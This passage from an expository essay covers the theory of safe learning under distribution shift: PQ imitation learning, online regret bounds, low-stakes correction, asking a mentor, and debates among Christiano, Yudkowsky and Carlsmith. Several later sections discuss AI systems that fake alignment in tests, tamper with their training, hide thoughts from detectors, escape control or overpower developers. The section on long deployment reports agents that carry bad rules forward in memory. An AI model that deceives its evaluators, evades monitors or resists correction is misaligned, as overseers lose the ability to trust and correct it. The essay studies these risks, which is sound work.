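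*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends PQ learning to imitation and is the most direct treatment of a policy. The learner gets labelled demonstrations from one environment and recordings of the same expert in another. These recordings show the states the expert visited but not the expert's actions, just as dashcam footage from a new city shows where good drivers went but not how they steered.

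The learner outputs a policy and a rule for when to stop. It must rarely stop in the old environment, and in the new one its expected cost before stopping must be at most slightly above the expert's over the same period. For policies that always take the same action in a given state, the method works as follows:

1. It keeps every candidate policy that fits all the demonstrations and picks one of them to drive.
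2. It uses the recordings to choose a small set of the other candidates as validators.
3. The chosen policy drives until a validator would take a different action, and then it stops.

Suppose all the demonstrations come from dry roads. A policy that brakes early on snow and one that doesn't would fit them equally well. If the method has chosen one of these policies to drive and the other as a validator, the car stops at the first snowy bend where they disagree.

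The validators address the compounding errors of the cloned driver by stopping the learner before it first departs from the expert. Until then, the learner visits only states that the expert would also visit, and the recordings are a sample of those states. Goel and colleagues prove that a small set of validators is enough to stop the learner in time in nearly all runs. The length of a run affects the guarantee only through the highest possible cost, provided that the same network chooses the action at every step.

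The guarantee still requires a lot of data. With a million candidate policies, 95 per cent confidence and one reasonable setting of the method, it takes about 78,000 demonstrations to limit the stopping rate in the old environment to 5 per cent. With the same number of recordings from the new environment, the extra cost there is at most about a quarter of the highest possible cost of a run. Cloning in an unchanged environment needed only 10,000 demonstrations for a much stronger guarantee.

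The method also requires the expert to have already worked in the new environment, so it can't prepare a system for a task that no trusted person has done. And a low cost before stopping doesn't make the stop itself safe, since the car could stop on a railway crossing. Goel and colleagues therefore also analyse runs in which the expert takes over when the learner stops. They prove that the total cost of such a run can be close to that of a run the expert controls throughout, which means that the learner seldom hands over a situation the expert can't recover from.

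## Learning during use, and errors that cannot be undone

When a car stops at a snowy bend and the expert takes over, developers can record what the expert does and train the car on it. If they kept monitoring which states the system reaches and correcting it there, they might not need a certificate before release. The theory of online learning, in which a system learns while it is in use, provides guarantees for this approach that don't depend on any fixed state distribution.

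### A limit on total error

In the standard model, each of T rounds gives a learner a state, and the learner chooses an action and then finds out which action was correct. The states can come from any source, even an opponent trying to cause errors. Regret is the learner's total loss minus that of the best single policy in a known set, judged on the same states. A no-regret guarantee ensures that regret grows more slowly than T, so the average regret per decision shrinks towards zero. DAgger's proof uses such a guarantee.

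Hedge is one method that achieves this. It gives each of N candidate policies a weight and picks one at random in proportion to the weights. After each decision, it lowers the weights of the policies that would have been wrong. If losses lie between 0 and 1, Hedge's expected regret is at most √(T · ln N / 2). With 3,000 candidates, this bound is almost exactly 2√T.

| Decisions, T | Limit on total regret, 2√T | Average per decision |
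|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 0.2 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 0.002 |

The density ratio C doesn't appear in the bound. If a chatbot's users all switch from English to Hindi halfway through 10,000 decisions, the limit is still 200. But if no candidate policy handles both languages, even the best one does badly, so low regret doesn't mean the chatbot does well.

A limit of 200 allows 200 complete failures beyond those of the best policy, and they can come at any time. If the system sorts customer emails and each mistake costs $5, the excess cost is at most $1,000, or 10 cents a decision. The same guarantee is worthless if a single mistake could destroy a power station. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) points out that a guarantee about average regret implicitly assumes that catastrophe is impossible.

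Judging both policies on the same states also hides the harm done by reaching bad states. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, illustrate this with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward for ever and the other to low reward for ever, and the agent can't tell which is which. Suppose that each step is worth 1 in Heaven and 0 in Hell, and that a mentor goes to Heaven while the agent goes to Hell. The agent's shortfall has two parts:

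- **State-based regret:** the mentor's reward on its own states, minus what the mentor's policy would earn on the agent's states.
- **Action-based regret:** what the mentor's policy would earn on the agent's states, minus what the agent earns there.

Over 10,000 steps, the state-based regret is 9,999. The action-based regret is zero because every action in Hell is equally good. The standard comparison includes only the action-based regret, so this agent counts as a success.

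### When every error is cheap

In 2021 Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, described low stakes as a condition under which online correction would be enough. A situation is low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of the system's decisions, and care only about its average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain.

Let ρ be the most that one decision can change the expected outcome if an aligned system makes every later decision. It resembles DAgger's recovery cost u. Let k be the number of decisions that pass before the system has learned from a given one. Christiano's goal is for the system's total result to fall short of an aligned system's by at most a constant multiple of

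ρ · k · √T.

Suppose the constant is 1, ρ is $10 and k is 5. Over 10,000 decisions, the limit is $5,000, or 50 cents a decision. If one decision could ruin a business worth $10 million, the limit would be $5 billion, which is 500 times the most the business could lose.

When the condition holds, developers don't have to anticipate new states. If lava only scorched the robot's wheels, Alice could add a penalty after the first few crossings and would lose only a few sets of wheels. An average permits a few complete failures in rare states, but these also do little harm when the condition holds.

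Christiano's argument has gaps even in this setting. The regret bound for the usual training method holds for convex losses, which neural networks don't have. He expected networks to behave similarly because the experiments he knew of were consistent with that. The feedback must also be correct in each new state, so, as a commenter noted, the training signal must generalise even if the model doesn't have to. Christiano also warned that if people can't understand what AI systems are doing, a situation could deteriorate through thousands of small decisions.

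He proposed the low-stakes condition to isolate the problem of finding a good objective, and didn't expect it to hold in general. The condition requires, among other things, that no AI system can quickly corrupt its own training or seize resources, so it becomes harder to meet as systems become more capable.

Richard Ngo used the same idea to extend outer and inner alignment to systems that keep learning while in use. If a few corrections would change a system's goals before it could do serious damage, developers can blame a bad outcome on the rewards they gave during use. If the goals survive many corrections, better rewards at that stage would not have helped. Whether 10, 1,000 or 100,000 updates is too many depends on how quickly the system could cause a catastrophe. One commenter replied that a system capable of planning its own escape would probably tamper with its training, so feedback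 would have little effect however quickly it came.

### Training where failure is survivable

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2022, in a piece MIRI publishes in a later edition, that this kind of correction can't cover the states that matter most. Operators have to see a bad action, score it and retrain the system. If the system is powerful enough to kill everyone, a bad enough action leaves nobody to score it. He concludes that operators must train the system in states where people would survive a failure, but need the guarantee to hold in states where people wouldn't.

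Alice could have added lava to her training maps if she had thought of it, but thinking of the dangerous state doesn't help in Yudkowsky's case, because nobody can safely collect failures from it. Its probability in training has to be zero, so no finite density ratio covers it.

Yudkowsky adds that greater ability gives a system new options and new ways of thinking, so some faults may first appear at dangerous levels of ability. For example, a system gains nothing by planning to overpower its developers until it has a real chance of success. Developers could try to produce such faults early in a laboratory, but they would have to foresee all the important ones and reproduce them accurately enough for the solutions to carry over. He doesn't consider alignment impossible in principle, and thinks people would solve it within a hundred years if they had unlimited retries.

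In a later discussion, he supposed that 24 things change between the survivable setting and the lethal one. Developers see early signs of 12, anticipate another six and miss the last six. Two-thirds of their solutions survive the changes they missed, one-third fail, and everyone dies. A commenter objected that the solutions should back each other up, so that it would be enough for two-thirds to survive.

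Their disagreement depends on whether safety requires all the solutions or only one, and on whether the solutions fail independently. Suppose there are six, each with an independent two-in-three chance of surviving. If safety requires all six, the chance of success is about 9 per cent. If any one of them is enough, it is 99.9 per cent. But if they all depend on the same assumption, they survive or fail together, and the chance is 67 per cent in either case. A system that actively looks for gaps would make the failures less likely to be independent.

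Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research questioned why so much should change at once, since large jumps are uncommon in machine learning. He thought the step to dangerous states would be frightening mainly if the systems were already working against their developers.

### Asking a mentor

A system can learn that an action is dangerous without trying it if it can ask someone. Plaut, Zhu and Russell study an agent that can ask a mentor what to do in its current state. They score each step by the probability of avoiding catastrophe and multiply the scores, so an agent that is 99 per cent safe at each step has about a 0.004 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 steps. They therefore require the agent's total excess chance of catastrophe, compared with the mentor's, to approach zero as the number of steps grows. The share of steps on which it asks for help must also approach zero.

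In general, no agent can match its mentor's safety while asking for help on a shrinking share of steps. Suppose that states are numbers between 0 and 1, divided into 10,000 equal sections, and that one of two actions is perfectly safe in each section. The other action carries a risk of at most 1 in 20,000. Knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help predict it in the next, so an agent that has asked about only a few sections has to guess in the rest. Its average risk is about 1 in 80,000 per step. Over a million steps, its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about four in a million, while the mentor would certainly avoid it. The proof uses more sections for longer runs, so an agent that asks on a shrinking share of steps never asks about enough of them to match the mentor.

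The problem becomes solvable if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an ordinary online learner could learn. The agent mostly follows a version of Hedge, but it asks for help before taking an action that the mentor has not taken in any state similar to the current one. This works under Plaut and colleagues' assumption of local generalisation, which means that an action the mentor takes in one state is nearly as safe in similar states. Their 2025 paper extends the result to agents that must also earn reward in worlds like Heaven or Hell, and it counts both state-based and action-based regret.

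The amount of help the agent needs can be enormous. In the 2025 result, the limits on requests and regret both grow roughly as

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

where n is the number of features that describe a state. Ignoring constants, a million steps allow about 32,000 requests with one feature and about 530,000 with ten. With ten features, the limit wouldn't fall below one request per hundred steps until the agent had taken about 10^44 steps. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting with existing data could greatly reduce this.

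The method also needs an exact measure of how similar two states are, which the paper compares to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. The Lavaland robots that classified lava as the target had no such detector. The mentor also has to know what is safe, and may not know this for actions that no person has ever taken.

### Working up from safer cases

Many critics of Yudkowsky accept that some attempt at alignment will have to succeed without a trial run. Christiano accepts this in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), but rejects the further claim that nobody can learn about alignment from earlier experiments and failures.

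People can learn by gradually increasing what AI systems can affect. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes advanced AI as a series of increasingly useful systems, in which people learn to make each system safe by using the one before. OpenAI accepts that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for future ones. If each generation could do ten times as much damage as the last, 200 errors might be tolerable for several generations, but eventually a single error would do too much damage. People would have to decide whether to release that generation using evidence from weaker ones.

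Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, criticised the statement because he thought it favoured releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* argues that if superintelligence has a decent chance of causing extinction, developers should wait until they know how to avoid it.

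The philosopher Joe Carlsmith proposes a more careful order, in which developers increase a system's abilities only while it has no dangerous options, test it again thoroughly, and only then give it those options. He argues that predicting what a familiar system will do with new options is easier than predicting the effects of new options and new abilities together. But he notes that safe tests become scarcer as ability grows, because a very persuasive system might be dangerous even to talk to.

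Developers could also try to limit the harm in the states a system can reach, whatever its goals. *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024), also by Carlsmith, recommends making sure that no single AI system could take over the world even if it tried. He considers this harder for groups of AI systems, because people may need some powerful systems to restrain others, and those systems might cooperate with each other.

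Simulation is another way to get evidence about dangerous states without entering them. Developers could give a system an apparent chance to escape and see whether it tries. This relies on the untested assumption that the system believes the simulation, and current models often notice that something is unusual. Carlsmith points out that some dangerous options, such as those created by future technology, may be much harder to fake than to recognise as fake. Altering a system's internal picture of the world might help, but he doesn't think developers can count on simulated options.

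Generalising from lower-stakes cases to dangerous ones depends on the absence of deception. Carlsmith is confident that a close friend wouldn't kill him given the chance, though the friend has never had one, and engineers landed people on the Moon after practising in less dangerous conditions. For AI, he proposes making a system follow instructions on safe inputs, checking that it isn't faking, and then studying what else could make it behave differently on dangerous inputs. If the system isn't trying to mislead anyone, he sees less reason to expect a sudden change. Ruling out deception removes one explanation for failure but doesn't show that the system will behave safely on the new inputs. He is most worried about the check for faking, because a competent deceiver would behave just like a safe system in every test.

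### Drift during long deployment

A system might also become misaligned without facing a single decisive choice. *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, on Redwood Research's blog, describes how this could happen to an agent that is used for a long time. As its memory grows, it moves further from the states it was trained on. Developers keep correcting the faults they find, until the only faults left are those their detectors miss.

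An agent's memory is part of its state, so an agent with a year of notes is in a state that no short training run contained. That alone doesn't make its behaviour worse, but the agents in *The Memory Trap* carried bad rules into new tasks through their notes. The experiment didn't follow agents through months of ordinary work, so it doesn't show how often such rules arise or whether they accumulate.

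Correction creates a selection effect, because the faults that remain are the ones the detectors miss. Suppose an agent picks up ten new faults a month, and developers detect and remove nine of them. After a year, it has 12 faults instead of 120, and the detectors find none. Correction has helped a great deal, but the clean result is no evidence that the remaining faults are harmless. An online guarantee doesn't help, because it limits only the loss that the feedback records, and the feedback records no loss from these faults.

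Correction can also change which faults arise. Yudkowsky argues that training a system against a detector of bad thoughts partly rewards making those thoughts harder to detect. Carlsmith considers this much less likely if developers use the detector only to check finished systems. Suppose that half of all training runs produce a faulty system, and that the detector catches 90 per cent of faulty systems and raises no false alarms. If developers discard every system it flags and train again, about 9 per cent of the systems that pass are faulty. If instead 99 runs in 100 produce a faulty system, about 91 per cent of the systems that pass are faulty. Repeated checking therefore works well only if training already produces a reasonable share of sound systems.

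Slow drift gives people more time to respond. Carlsmith considers AI systems that each seize some power without coordinating. If two escape human control six months apart, people may have dealt with the first before the second escapes. This is much less likely if the escapes are days apart. But the extra time helps only if someone notices the first escape.
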